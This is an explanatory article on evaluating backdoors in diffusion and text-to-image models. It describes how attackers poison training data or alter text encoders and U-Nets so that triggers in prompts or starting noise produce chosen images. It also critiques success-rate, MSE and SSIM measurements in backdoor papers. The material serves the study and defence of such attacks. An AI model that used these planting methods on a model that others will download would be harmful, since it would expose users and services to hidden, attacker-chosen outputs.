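# Evaluating backdoors in diffusion and text-to-image models

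## How diffusion models make images and how a backdoor enters them

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion use a written prompt to steer this process. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into such a model. The model generates images normally unless its input contains a particular signal, called the trigger, which makes it generate an output the attacker chose, called the target. The trigger can be a pattern in the starting noise or a character or phrase in the prompt. Evaluating a backdoor means measuring how reliably the trigger produces the target, how well the model works without the trigger, and whether anything else activates the backdoor.

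### From image to noise and back

Most of the backdoor literature builds on a recipe from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, which usually goes by the initials DDPM. Its forward process takes a training image $x_0$ and adds a little Gaussian noise (independent random values from a bell curve) at each of $T$ steps. There is nothing to learn here. A fixed schedule of small numbers $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_T$ sets how much noise each step adds, and because Gaussian noise added to Gaussian noise is still Gaussian, nobody has to run the steps one at a time. Write $\alpha_t = 1 - \beta_t$, and let $\bar\alpha_t$ be the product of $\alpha_1$ up to $\alpha_t$. The noisy image at step $t$ is then

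$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, I).$$

Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and increased $\beta_t$ linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. Under that schedule, the weight on the original image, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, falls to about 0.28 by step 500 and below 0.01 by step 1,000, so $x_T$ is practically pure noise.

The reverse process is the part that the network learns. In each round of training, the procedure picks an image, a random step $t$ and a random noise sample $\epsilon$, mixes them by the formula above, and has the network guess the noise from the mixture. The loss is the squared error of the guess:

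$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big\|^2 .$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$. To make a new image, the model starts with pure noise $x_T$. At each step until step 0, it estimates the noise in the current image, subtracts a fraction of that estimate and adds a small amount of fresh noise.

That loop is a sampler, a procedure that uses a trained network to turn noise into an image. Sampling is slow. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) reports that generating 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels takes around 20 hours on one graphics card, compared with less than a minute for a generative adversarial network, an older kind of generator that needs a single pass. This slows evaluation too, since many of the scores evaluators use need thousands of images.

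Song and colleagues also found the way round it. The training loss depends only on how noisy $x_t$ is relative to $x_0$, and many different step-by-step processes share that relationship, so one trained network serves all of them. Their update rule first uses the network's noise estimate to predict the finished image,

$$\hat x_0 = \big(x_t - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\big)\big/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,,$$

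and then moves to a slightly less noisy version of that prediction:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + \sigma_t z .$$

The last term adds fresh noise, and $\sigma_t$ sets how much. One setting reproduces DDPM sampling. Setting $\sigma_t$ to zero gives the DDIM sampler, which adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise alone determines the final image. DDIM can also skip steps. The survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) gives the example of visiting only steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, which halves generation time but somewhat reduces quality. Song and colleagues reported speed-ups of 10 to 50 times. They noted that the DDIM rule resembles a basic numerical method for solving a differential equation. Later samplers such as DPM-Solver apply better methods to the same kind of equation.

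### The parts of Stable Diffusion, and where attackers intervene

Running this process on every pixel of a large picture takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis With Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2022) reduced the computation by running the diffusion model only on compressed images, called latents. A pretrained autoencoder converts an image into a latent, which is a small grid of numbers, and can convert a latent back into pixels. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, which follows this design, a 512 by 512 pixel picture becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers in each cell.

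A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of one). The denoising network, called a U-Net, takes in these vectors through cross-attention layers. Each of these layers scores how well each position in the image grid matches each token, then mixes information from the tokens into that position in proportion to the scores. This happens at every denoising step, so a change in the text vectors affects the whole generation process.

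In a noise-triggered attack, the attacker trains the denoising network to produce the target when the starting noise contains a certain pattern, such as a small white box. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (Truong and Le, 2025) identifies BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion as the notable attacks of this kind.

Text-triggered attacks can target more parts of the model. An attacker can retrain only the text encoder, so that a prompt containing a certain non-Latin character produces the vectors of a different, hidden prompt, such as "a cat wearing glasses" in Truong and Le's example. The denoising network then works normally but generates an image from the wrong vectors. An attacker can instead leave the text encoder unchanged and train the denoising network, including its cross-attention layers, to respond to the trigger.

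Which defences can work depends on where the backdoor is. Replacing a tampered text encoder with a clean copy removes the backdoor, but doesn't help if the tampering is in the denoising network. Truong and Le criticise defences that examine only text encoders and attention layers because they cannot resist attacks on the U-Net. Their own defence covers the U-Net but not text encoders.

### How training plants the backdoor

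The attacker mixes poisoned samples, which carry the trigger and the target, into the training data. The poison rate is the share of training samples that are poisoned. At a rate of 10 per cent, a training set of 50,000 samples contains 5,000 poisoned ones, and the model learns ordinary generation from the other 45,000. The rate matters when judging claims about defences, because a heavily poisoned model may be easier to detect. Truong and Le say that two earlier detectors, Elijah and TERD, work well only at high poison rates and with simple triggers, though they make this claim while presenting a competing method.

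For a text trigger, a poisoned sample can be as plain as an image of the target with the trigger in its caption. A noise trigger takes more, because the trigger has to end up inside the starting noise. The attacker therefore changes the forward process for the poisoned samples. Truong and Le write the changed step in a general form that covers all three noise-triggered attacks. With $\delta$ for the trigger and a star for quantities on the poisoned path, it is

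$$x_t^* = a(t)\,x_{t-1}^* + b(t)\,\delta + \sqrt{c(t)}\;\epsilon .$$

Each step keeps a portion $a(t)$ of the previous image, adds a portion $b(t)$ of the trigger, and adds noise with variance $c(t)$. Setting $a(t)=\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, $b(t)=0$ and $c(t)=1-\alpha_t$ gives the clean process. The attacks differ in the $a(t)$, $b(t)$ and $c(t)$ they use.

Applying the step repeatedly from the target image $x_0^*$ gives

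$$x_t^* = A_t\,x_0^* + B_t\,\delta + C_t\,\epsilon ,$$

where $A_t$ is the product of the $a$'s so far, $B_t = a(t)B_{t-1} + b(t)$ and $C_t^2 = a(t)^2C_{t-1}^2 + c(t)$, with $B_0$ and $C_0$ equal to zero. By the last step $A_T$ is close to zero, so the target image has faded out and what remains is noise with the trigger stamped on it. A network that learns to run this path backwards will take trigger-stamped noise and turn it into the target, removing some of the trigger at each step as it goes.

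The argument that samplers are interchangeable assumes that noisy images follow the clean formula for $x_t$. Triggered images do not follow it because they contain the extra term $B_t\delta$, and how much of that term each step removes depends on the sampler's update rule. A backdoor that works under DDPM sampling may therefore fail under DDIM with the same weights, so a success rate for a noise trigger means little unless the sampler is also reported. VillanDiffusion was developed partly to address this dependence on the sampler, and Truong and Le describe it as a generalisation of BadDiffusion to a range of samplers and model types.

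### Who is at risk, and from whom

In the usual threat model, the victim downloads a model that already contains a backdoor. Truong and Le imagine a startup that takes a compromised model from an open platform such as Hugging Face and builds a paid service on it. When the trigger appears, the service gives customers harmful or copyright-infringing images. The startup may well have tested the model first, but tests with ordinary prompts would not reveal the backdoor because they produce normal images.

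Besides full models, public hubs offer training datasets and adapters, which are small files of extra weights that change a base model's style or teach it a new subject. What an attacker can do depends on which of these they publish. Someone who publishes a model controls its weights and its whole training procedure, while someone who publishes a dataset controls only the images and captions, which the victim then trains on with the standard loss. Data alone can be enough for some text triggers, but the noise-triggered attacks above require changes to the forward process and the loss, so someone who can only upload data can't carry them out.

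Anyone who can type a prompt can enter a text trigger at generation time, and an innocent user might paste one in with a borrowed prompt. A noise trigger is harder to deliver because most services draw the starting noise themselves. The attacker needs some control over that noise, or an application that feeds outside images into the diffusion process. Truong and Le mention one such application, adversarial purification, in which a diffusion model adds noise to an image and then denoises it to remove tampering before the image goes to a classifier. A text trigger therefore looks like the more practical threat to a typical hosted text-to-image service, even though much of the early and more mathematical work concerns noise triggers.

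### BackdoorDM and its general objective

For some time, these attacks were hard to compare because each group tested its own method differently. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) aims to fix this with a common benchmark of nine attacks and four defences. It sorts the attackers' aims into five types of target: a fixed image, an image patch, a replaced object, an added object and an added style. Lin and colleagues first posted the paper on 17 February 2025 and revised it on 21 July. It then appeared in the Datasets and Benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference.

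The paper's versions differ in ways that affect how to read its numbers. The preprint's full text appears to be the earlier version. It names GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text, as the judge of generated pictures, and it lists two analysis tools. The abstract that Lin and colleagues published at NeurIPS refers more generally to a multimodal large language model as judge, and it lists three visualisation tools. What looks like a copy of the project's model card on AlphaNeural still lists GPT-4o evaluation logs and labels its scores accordingly, so the released results probably rest on that judge. Even so, the published scores could differ from those in the preprint, since a different judge can change the measured success rate for the same backdoored model.

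The benchmark also puts the attacks into a single framework. Its general training objective has one term for text triggers, one for noise triggers and one that keeps clean behaviour intact. In simplified notation:

$$\mathcal L(\theta) = \mathcal L_{\text{text}} + \mathcal L_{\text{noise}} + \mathcal L_{\text{clean}} .$$

An attack with only one kind of trigger drops the term for the other. If $p$ is a prompt, $p \oplus s$ the same prompt with a text trigger $s$ in it, and $\tau$ the text encoder, one can write the terms roughly as

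$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal L_{\text{text}} &= \mathbb E\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^{\text{tar}},\,t,\,\tau(p\oplus s))\big\|^2,\\
\mathcal L_{\text{noise}} &= \mathbb E\,\big\|r_t - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^{*},\,t,\,\tau(p))\big\|^2,\\
\mathcal L_{\text{clean}} &= \mathbb E\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\,t,\,\tau(p))\big\|^2 .
\end{aligned}$$

The text term trains the network to treat a noisy image of the target, $x_t^{\text{tar}}$, as the right match for a triggered prompt. Attacks on the text encoder achieve the same result with a loss that pulls the triggered prompt's vectors towards those of the attacker's prompt. To test the attack, an evaluator generates images from many triggered prompts and measures the attack success rate, which is the share of images that a judge says show the target. If the attacker wanted to change only one object in the scene, the evaluator also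 has to measure the preservation rate, which is how much of the prompt's other content survived.

In the noise term, $x_t^*$ is a point on the poisoned path and $r_t$ is the output the attack trains the model to predict there. For a model without prompts, $\tau(p)$ drops out. The evaluator adds the trigger to many samples of starting noise, runs a specified sampler and examines the outputs. When the target is one fixed image, the natural measure is target fidelity, or how closely each output matches that image.

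The clean term is the ordinary diffusion loss, now with the prompt included. It corresponds to clean utility, which is how well the model generates images when no trigger is present, preferably compared with the same model before the attack. A low training loss does not guarantee high clean utility, because the loss measures error in the model's noise predictions rather than the quality of the finished images.

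This general form has no term for near misses, such as a prompt containing a character that only looks like the trigger, or starting noise that carries half of the pattern. Because poisoned samples contain the full trigger and clean samples contain none of it, the objective doesn't determine how the model responds to inputs in between. The model may treat these inputs as clean or produce the target anyway, and an evaluator can find out only by testing them.

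## Why a classifier's attack success rate does not carry over

The attack success rate (ASR) comes from research on backdoors in classifiers, which began several years before similar research on diffusion models. A classifier gives each input one label from a fixed list. For image classifiers, *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) defines ASR as the probability that the model predicts the attacker's target label when the image contains the trigger. *BITE* (2022), which studies text classifiers, counts only test inputs whose true label differs from the target label. Without that condition, an attacker whose target label was "horse" would get credit for every photograph of a horse that the model classified correctly.

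In symbols, let $f$ be the classifier, $x_i \oplus s$ the $i$-th test input with the trigger $s$ added, $y_i$ its true label and $y^*$ the attacker's label. Then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i\oplus s)=y^*\big], \qquad y_i \neq y^*,$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two labels agree and 0 if they don't. This number is easy to interpret because the list of labels is finite, each input gets exactly one output, and checking for success means comparing two labels, which takes no judgement. None of this holds for a text-to-image model.

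### What changes when the output is an image

Generated images don't come from a fixed list, as a classifier's labels do. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) points out that an image also carries far more information than a label, so an attacker can tamper with more of it. An attack can also succeed in one respect and fail in another. Lin and colleagues tested several attacks that should turn a dog into a cat and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. RickRolling, which retrains the text encoder, produced a cat in 96.8 per cent of images according to GPT-4o, but preserved only 5.5 per cent of the prompt's other content. EvilEdit, which writes the backdoor directly into the cross-attention weights, produced a cat in 61.1 per cent of images and preserved about 85 per cent of the other content. RickRolling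 therefore has a much higher attack success rate, although it mostly fails to change only the one object.

One prompt also has many possible outputs. Because the starting noise changes, the same triggered prompt can produce the target on one run and an ordinary picture on the next. Fixing the seed (the number that determines the random noise) makes a run repeatable, but it only selects one of the possible images. With a noise trigger, the starting noise is itself the input, so each input has a single output under DDIM, though not under DDPM. The variation also matters for tests of defences. *BlackMirror* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, notes that attacks do not always reach a 100 per cent success rate, so its evaluation checks whether each triggered prompt had the intended effect.

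Finally, the measured success rate depends on which model judges the images. Lin and colleagues scored EvilEdit at 61.1 per cent with GPT-4o and 37.1 per cent with an image classifier.

Prompts are another source of variation, since generators have no standard labelled test set. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) used ChatGPT to write simple prompts such as "a dog on the sofa", because captions from MS-COCO, a widely used collection of captioned photographs, were often too generic or noisy for judging one object. Lin and colleagues used MS-COCO captions, and the BiBadDiff attack had a success rate of only 34.1 per cent in their test. They suggest that the more complex captions may be the reason, since BiBadDiff's developers had tested it on short templates like "A photo of a [class name]".

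### Five types of target

What counts as success depends on which of Lin and colleagues' five types of target the attacker chose:

- A fixed image is one particular picture that the model should reproduce whenever the trigger is present. In their tests it was a picture of a cat, and for BadDiffusion the trigger was a grey box in the starting noise.
- An image patch is a pattern stamped on an otherwise normal picture. Zhai and colleagues put a patch of 128 by 128 pixels in the upper left corner, in one case a smiling face drawn with lines. The pattern can also cover the whole image as a faint overlay.
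- Object replacement swaps one thing for another. With the trigger added, Zhai and colleagues' prompt about a dog sitting in an overturned umbrella should give a cat in the umbrella.
- Object addition puts in something extra, such as a zebra next to the dog, or three dogs where the prompt mentions one. Lin and colleagues proposed this type themselves and adapted existing attacks to demonstrate it.
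- An added style changes the look of the whole picture, for example by turning it into a black and white photo or a watercolour.

The table lists suitable measures for each type. It leaves out clean utility, which matters for all five types. MSE and SSIM compare two images directly. A CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text, using a model trained on images and their captions.

| Target type | Does the target appear? | Does the rest of the prompt survive? |
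|---|---|---|
| Fixed image | MSE or SSIM against the target image | Not applicable, since the target replaces everything |
| Image patch | MSE within the patch area, or ASR from a judge that has seen the patch | Preservation rate, ignoring the patch |
| Object replacement | ASR from a classifier or a yes/no question, with a CLIP score against the target prompt | Preservation rate, leaving out the replaced object |
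| Object addition | ASR from a question about the new object or the new number | Preservation rate, including the original object |
| Added style | ASR from a question about the style, with a CLIP score against the target prompt | Preservation rate, leaving out words about style |

The exclusions in the last column can leave little to measure. In an example that Lin and colleagues give to GPT-4o, the prompt describes three black dogs running on the beach and the backdoor replaces the dogs. That leaves only the beach to ask about, so the image's preservation rate can only be 0 or 100 per cent.

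### One name for six measurements

Papers on image generators still report an "ASR", and the term covers at least six different procedures:

- For fixed images, *TooBad* (2026) counts outputs that lie within a low distance of the target, while Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BadRSSD*, count outputs whose SSIM exceeds a threshold.
- Zhai and colleagues train a separate classifier for each type of backdoor to recognise images that the backdoor has altered.
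- Lin and colleagues use a general classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and count an image if its predicted label is on a list they compiled for the target.
- *PEPPER* (2025), a paper on defences, computes one of its two success rates with CLIP.
- Lin and colleagues' main measure is GPT-4o's answer to a yes/no question, such as whether the image contains a cat.
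- *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) includes a human rate, for which annotators look at 100 images per model, with one annotator per image.

These procedures can give very different numbers for what looks like the same attack. Zhai and colleagues report 65.8 per cent for their own dog-to-cat backdoor, using the classifier they trained for it. Lin and colleagues ran the attack and measured 24.8 per cent with the ImageNet classifier and 40.3 per cent with GPT-4o. The choice of judge may not explain the whole gap, because Zhai and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Lin and colleagues attacked version 1.5. Someone who saw only the three percentages could not tell how much of the difference came from the attack and how much from the measurement.

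Even when a paper compares attacks under a single judge, the ranking can depend on which judge it uses. The ImageNet classifier gives EvilEdit a success rate of 37.1 per cent, below the 43.3 per cent for an attack based on DreamBooth, a method for teaching a model a new subject. GPT-4o reverses the order, with 61.1 per cent for EvilEdit and 51.3 per cent for the DreamBooth attack.

### Counting images or counting prompts

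Suppose a triggered prompt produces the target in 30 per cent of images, and an evaluator generates ten images from each prompt with ten different seeds. The share of images that show the target is 30 per cent. The evaluator could instead call a prompt successful if any of its ten images shows the target. If the images succeed or fail independently, the rate becomes

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97,$$

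or 97 per cent, for the same model and the same images.

Which count to use depends on the situation. An attacker who can keep generating until the target appears cares about the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If an innocent user pastes in a borrowed prompt and generates one picture, the 30 per cent chance for a single image is what matters.

The calculation also assumes that every prompt has the same 30 per cent chance. If the backdoor always worked on 30 per cent of prompts and never on the others, both counts would be 30 per cent. Reporting both therefore helps show whether the backdoor fails at random or on particular prompts. However, counting any success in ten magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly detects the target in 2 per cent of ordinary images, a clean model would have a success rate of about 18 per cent.

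Lin and colleagues define ASR as a share of images. *Tuning Just Enough* defines it as the share of triggered prompts whose generated image meets the attacker's aim. The two definitions can give different rates only when an evaluator generates several images per prompt.

Averaging raises a similar problem. In *Awakening the Hydra*, several attackers plant backdoors in one model, each with its own set of concept pairs (what the prompt asks for and what the attacker wants instead). The paper averages the success rate over each attacker's pairs, then across attackers. If one attacker has 10 pairs that always work and another has 90 that work half the time, averaging by attacker gives 75 per cent, while averaging over all the pairs gives 55. The two methods give the same result when the attackers have equal numbers of pairs.

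### Subtracting what a clean model already does

Some prompts produce the target even in a clean model. Suppose a backdoor adds a black and white style, and many test prompts describe street scenes from the 1920s. If the backdoored model produces a black and white picture for 70 per cent of the triggered prompts, and a clean model does so for 40 per cent of the same prompts, the backdoor has raised the rate by only 30 percentage points.

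There is a precedent for this subtraction in work on text classifiers. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) proposes the attack success rate difference,

$$\text{ASRD} = \big|\,\text{ASR}(f_p, T_p) - \text{ASR}(f_c, T_p)\,\big| ,$$

where $f_p$ is a model trained on partly poisoned data, $f_c$ is the same kind of model trained on clean data, and $T_p$ is one set of triggered inputs that both models receive. The paper found that the trigger did not cause most of the misclassifications in its tests, and concluded that earlier work had greatly overestimated the power of stealthy attacks. For generators it would be safer to drop the absolute value, because it makes a backdoor that reduced the target's frequency look like a success. An evaluator can also give both models the same seeds and count the images in which only the backdoored model shows the target.

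The clean model has to be given the prompts with the trigger still in them, because a trigger can be an ordinary word that affects any model. *BlackMirror* lists test prompts for a version of VillanDiffusion whose trigger is "kitty", including one with the phrase "kitty placed on the mantel". A clean model would presumably draw a cat for many of these prompts. If the attacker's target were also a cat, and the test checked only whether the image contained a cat, much of the measured success would come from the word's normal meaning.

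How much the correction matters depends on the target. A clean model will rarely draw a cat when the prompt mentions only a dog, so the clean rate for that replacement is probably near zero. The clean rate could be substantial when the target is a common style. Zhai and colleagues' main results table gives an ASR for each backdoored model but only a dash for the clean one, so readers can't calculate the correction from it.

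### Where the rate works well

ASR is a natural measure when the attacker wants any image from a certain class. Chen, Song and Li (2023) studied this kind of target with noise triggers in *TrojDiff*. Such a target does not fit well into the five types above, and Lin and colleagues list TrojDiff under fixed images. In one experiment, a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, had to produce horses whenever the starting noise carried the trigger. A classifier with 93.36 per cent accuracy on test images labelled the outputs. This is close to the original setting because there is a short list of labels and a clear rule for a match. When the target was a single picture of Mickey Mouse, Chen and colleagues used MSE instead.

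The classifier recognised 90.0 per cent of real test photographs of horses. A backdoored DDPM model scored 90.1 per cent when the trigger was a faint Hello Kitty image blended into the noise, and 79.3 per cent when it was a white patch. Without the figure for real photographs, a reader might take 90.1 per cent to mean that one attack in ten had failed.

The experiment lacks a rate for the clean model. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so a clean model should produce a horse roughly one time in ten, and the backdoor's contribution is closer to 80 points than 90. The clean rate is harder to guess in another of their experiments, where the target was a handwritten 8, because the classifier was trained only on digits and may well have labelled some ordinary photographs as an 8.

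A model that drew the same convincing horse every time would score 100 per cent, so ASR also does not measure variety. It covers only inputs that contain the full trigger, so *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a separate false trigger rate for prompts that contain only part of it.

With those limits understood, an ASR for an image generator is usable if the evaluator reports:

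- the judge, including its version and the exact question or list of labels that defines success;
- the threshold, if the judge gives a score, and how the evaluator chose it;
- the number and source of the test inputs, and the sampler (Wang and colleagues' attack succeeded 92 per cent of the time with 1,000 DDPM steps but 72 per cent with 50 DDIM steps);
- the number of seeds per prompt, and whether the rate counts images or prompts;
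- the clean model's rate on the same triggered inputs, with the same judge and the same counting rule.

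## Measuring whether a fixed target image is reproduced

When the target is one fixed image, the evaluator can compare every triggered output with it directly, without having to decide what counts as a cat or a watercolour. The comparison is simple arithmetic, but the results are easy to misread once a paper averages them over thousands of outputs or turns them into a success rate.

### MSE and SSIM

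Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between matching pixel values. If $x$ is the output, $y$ is the target and each consists of $D$ numbers (height times width times three colours), then

$$\text{MSE}(x,y)=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}(x_j-y_j)^2 .$$

An exact copy has an MSE of zero. MSE doesn't depend on where the errors are or what pattern they form. With pixel values from 0 to 1, brightening the whole image by 0.1 gives an MSE of 0.01, and so does adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Because MSE averages over all pixels, a defect in one corner barely changes it. Chen and colleagues normally left a little noise in TrojDiff's white-patch trigger. When they made the patch completely white, the mean MSE against their Mickey Mouse target rose from 0.000015 to 0.0024, which a reader of a results table would still take for a near-perfect copy. In a parallel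 test with handwritten digits, the same change left a grey patch in the corner of the generated images.

The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Wang, Bovik, Sheikh and Simoncelli introduced in 2004, compares small windows of the two images:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2} .$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the mean pixel values in the two windows, $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ are the variances, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance, which is high when the windows get lighter and darker in the same places. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ keep the two fractions stable when the other terms are close to zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows. It is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for images with no structure in common.

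SSIM drops sharply with blur and speckle but only slightly with a moderate change in brightness. Evaluators often compute it on greyscale versions of the images, so a wrong colour may not lower the score. Both measures compare fixed positions, so an otherwise perfect copy of a detailed picture can score badly if it is shifted by a few pixels.

### What a complete failure scores

MSE depends on the range of the pixel values. Chen and colleagues note that DDPM works with pixel values of roughly -1 to 1, whereas image files usually convert to values from 0 to 1. The wider range doubles every pixel difference between two images and so quadruples their MSE. Two images with an MSE of 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale have an MSE of 0.2 on the -1 to 1 scale.

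The MSE when a backdoor attack fails completely also depends on the target image. In *DiffSafeMerge*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) merged two diffusion models, one or both containing a backdoor, by averaging their weights. With their defence in place, no triggered output matched the target. On CIFAR-10, the mean MSE was 0.2406 when the target was a hat and 0.3611 when it was a cat.

These two values were the same to four decimal places for every attack and every random seed. Varied pictures would hardly produce that, so the outputs must have been almost identical. They were probably black. *UIBDiffusion* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a DDPM model without a backdoor produces black images when its starting noise contains that paper's trigger. The MSE between a black image and the target depends on how bright the target is, which would explain the higher value for the cat.

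The MSE for total failure also depends on the type of model. Han and colleagues tested a noise conditional score network (NCSN), a relative of DDPM. Without a backdoor, it turned triggered noise into ordinary pictures, and the mean MSE against the hat was only 0.1062. Total failure can score 0.36, 0.24 or 0.11 in these experiments, so a reader needs to know the failure score to interpret an MSE of, say, 0.08. The simplest way to get it is to give a clean model the same triggered noise.

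### Why a mean MSE can mislead

Noise-triggered backdoors often either reproduce the target almost exactly or miss it altogether. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that hits score 0 and misses score 0.235. If the mean MSE is 0.02, the share of misses is

$$\frac{0.02}{0.235}\approx 0.085 ,$$

or about 8.5 per cent. The other 91.5 per cent are exact copies. A second model could have the same mean because every output is a slightly blurred version of the target. The first attacker gets the exact picture about eleven times in twelve, and the second never gets it. This matters for any table of mean MSEs, including the one in Lin and colleagues' benchmark.

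SSIM can help to show whether a few outputs missed the target completely or all of them were slightly wrong. In one of Han and colleagues' tests, with a shoe as the target and a poison rate of 5 per cent, the mean MSE was 0.0027 and the mean SSIM was 0.9898. Without poisoning, the MSE was 0.2405 and the SSIM was practically zero. If every output were either an exact copy or a complete miss, the MSE would correspond to a miss rate of 1.1 per cent and the SSIM to 1.0 per cent. The close agreement suggests that about one output in a hundred failed, rather than that every shoe was slightly wrong.

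Yet the paper gives an ASR of 100 per cent for this test. Rounding or a smaller sample could explain that. Han and colleagues say they used 10,000 images for MSE and SSIM, but they don't mention ASR when describing that sample.

### Turning distances into a success rate

A threshold $\kappa$ converts each MSE into a hit or a miss:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\text{MSE}(x_i,y)<\kappa\big].$$

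Zhang and colleagues set $\kappa$ at 0.05. They don't state the pixel range, so it is hard to say how strict this is. It allows a typical pixel error of $\sqrt{0.05}\approx 0.22$, which is about 22% of the range if pixels run from 0 to 1, and about 11% if they run from -1 to 1.

The exact threshold matters more when some outputs are partial copies than when every output is either a near-exact copy or a black square. One of the merged models, trained on CelebA-HQ faces, had a mean MSE of 0.0417 against the hat, which is below the threshold, yet only 48 per cent of its outputs counted as hits. Even if the hits were perfect, the other 52 per cent would have averaged only about 0.08, compared with 0.252 for a complete failure on that dataset. Many of them must therefore have been partial copies, and a slightly higher threshold could have raised the ASR a great deal.

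A higher threshold could count the wrong image as a match. In another test, Zhang and colleagues merged a model with a hat backdoor and a model with a cat backdoor. Plain averaging produced a model that always reproduced the hat but never the cat. Its mean MSE against the cat was still only 0.0861, less than a quarter of the score for complete failure. The outputs in the cat test were probably hats too, and the hat picture is closer to the cat picture than a black square is. With a threshold of 0.1, most of these outputs could have counted as cats. The SSIM of 0.215 shows much more clearly how little they resembled the cat picture.

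A histogram of the individual MSEs would show whether a clear gap separates hits from misses, and where a threshold could safely go. Without a histogram, an evaluator can report the ASR at two or three thresholds.

### Seeds and confidence intervals

An ASR is an estimate from a finite number of images. For each test on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues generated 1,024 triggered images with each of three seeds, or 3,072 in total. For CelebA-HQ, they generated 256 per seed, or 768 in total. They calculated a 95 per cent Wilson interval from the pooled count.

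The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty of a proportion. For $k$ hits among $n$ images, with $\hat p=k/n$ and $z=1.96$, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}} .$$

Take the result of no hits in 3,072 images. With $\hat p=0$, the square root reduces to $z/2n$. The lower end is then zero, and the upper end simplifies to

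$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}=\frac{3.84}{3072+3.84}\approx 0.00125 ,$$

or 0.125 per cent. The data are therefore compatible with a backdoor that still works about once in 800 attempts. For no hits in 768 images, the upper end is 0.498 per cent. The simpler textbook interval, $\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, would run from zero to zero in both cases, as if the experiment had proved that the backdoor was gone.

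These intervals also help in comparing methods. Zhang and colleagues ran the competing methods with only one seed. In one CIFAR-10 case, plain averaging had an ASR of 0.2 per cent, or two hits in 1,024 images, while their defence had none with the same seed. No hits in 1,024 images is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.37 per cent, so this comparison does not show that the defence did better. The evidence is much stronger where averaging left an ASR of 100 per cent.

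The interval covers only variation from the starting noise, because all three seeds used the same backdoored source models. Training the backdoor again might produce a model that behaves differently. To measure that variation, an evaluator would have to repeat the attack's training several times and report the spread between the resulting models.

### UIBDiffusion and TooBad

UIBDiffusion uses a faint, noise-like pattern as its trigger instead of a visible box or stop sign, partly to make the trigger harder for detectors to reconstruct. Han and colleagues generate the pattern with a method for fooling image classifiers. At a poison rate of 5 per cent, they report an ASR of 100 per cent and an SSIM of 0.98. VillanDiffusion had an ASR of 56 per cent and an SSIM of 0.69 at the same poison rate. Han and colleagues also report an ASR of 100 per cent for UIBDiffusion with eleven different samplers.

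Han and colleagues' two measures, ASR and SSIM, rank the attacks in the same order but differ on the size of the gap. If VillanDiffusion had produced only exact copies and black squares, its SSIM would have been about 0.56. The actual figure is higher, so some of the failures probably resembled the target hat, unless the ASR came from a small sample. Their definition of ASR, the percentage of triggered samples that give the target image, has no numerical threshold for a partial copy.

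Their attack was far weaker on NCSN, where it needed a poison rate of 98 per cent to reach an ASR of 82 per cent. The SSIM was then only 0.69, so many of the successes must have been imperfect copies of the target. If the 82 per cent comes from the 100 images the paper displays for that test, its Wilson interval runs from 73 to 88 per cent.

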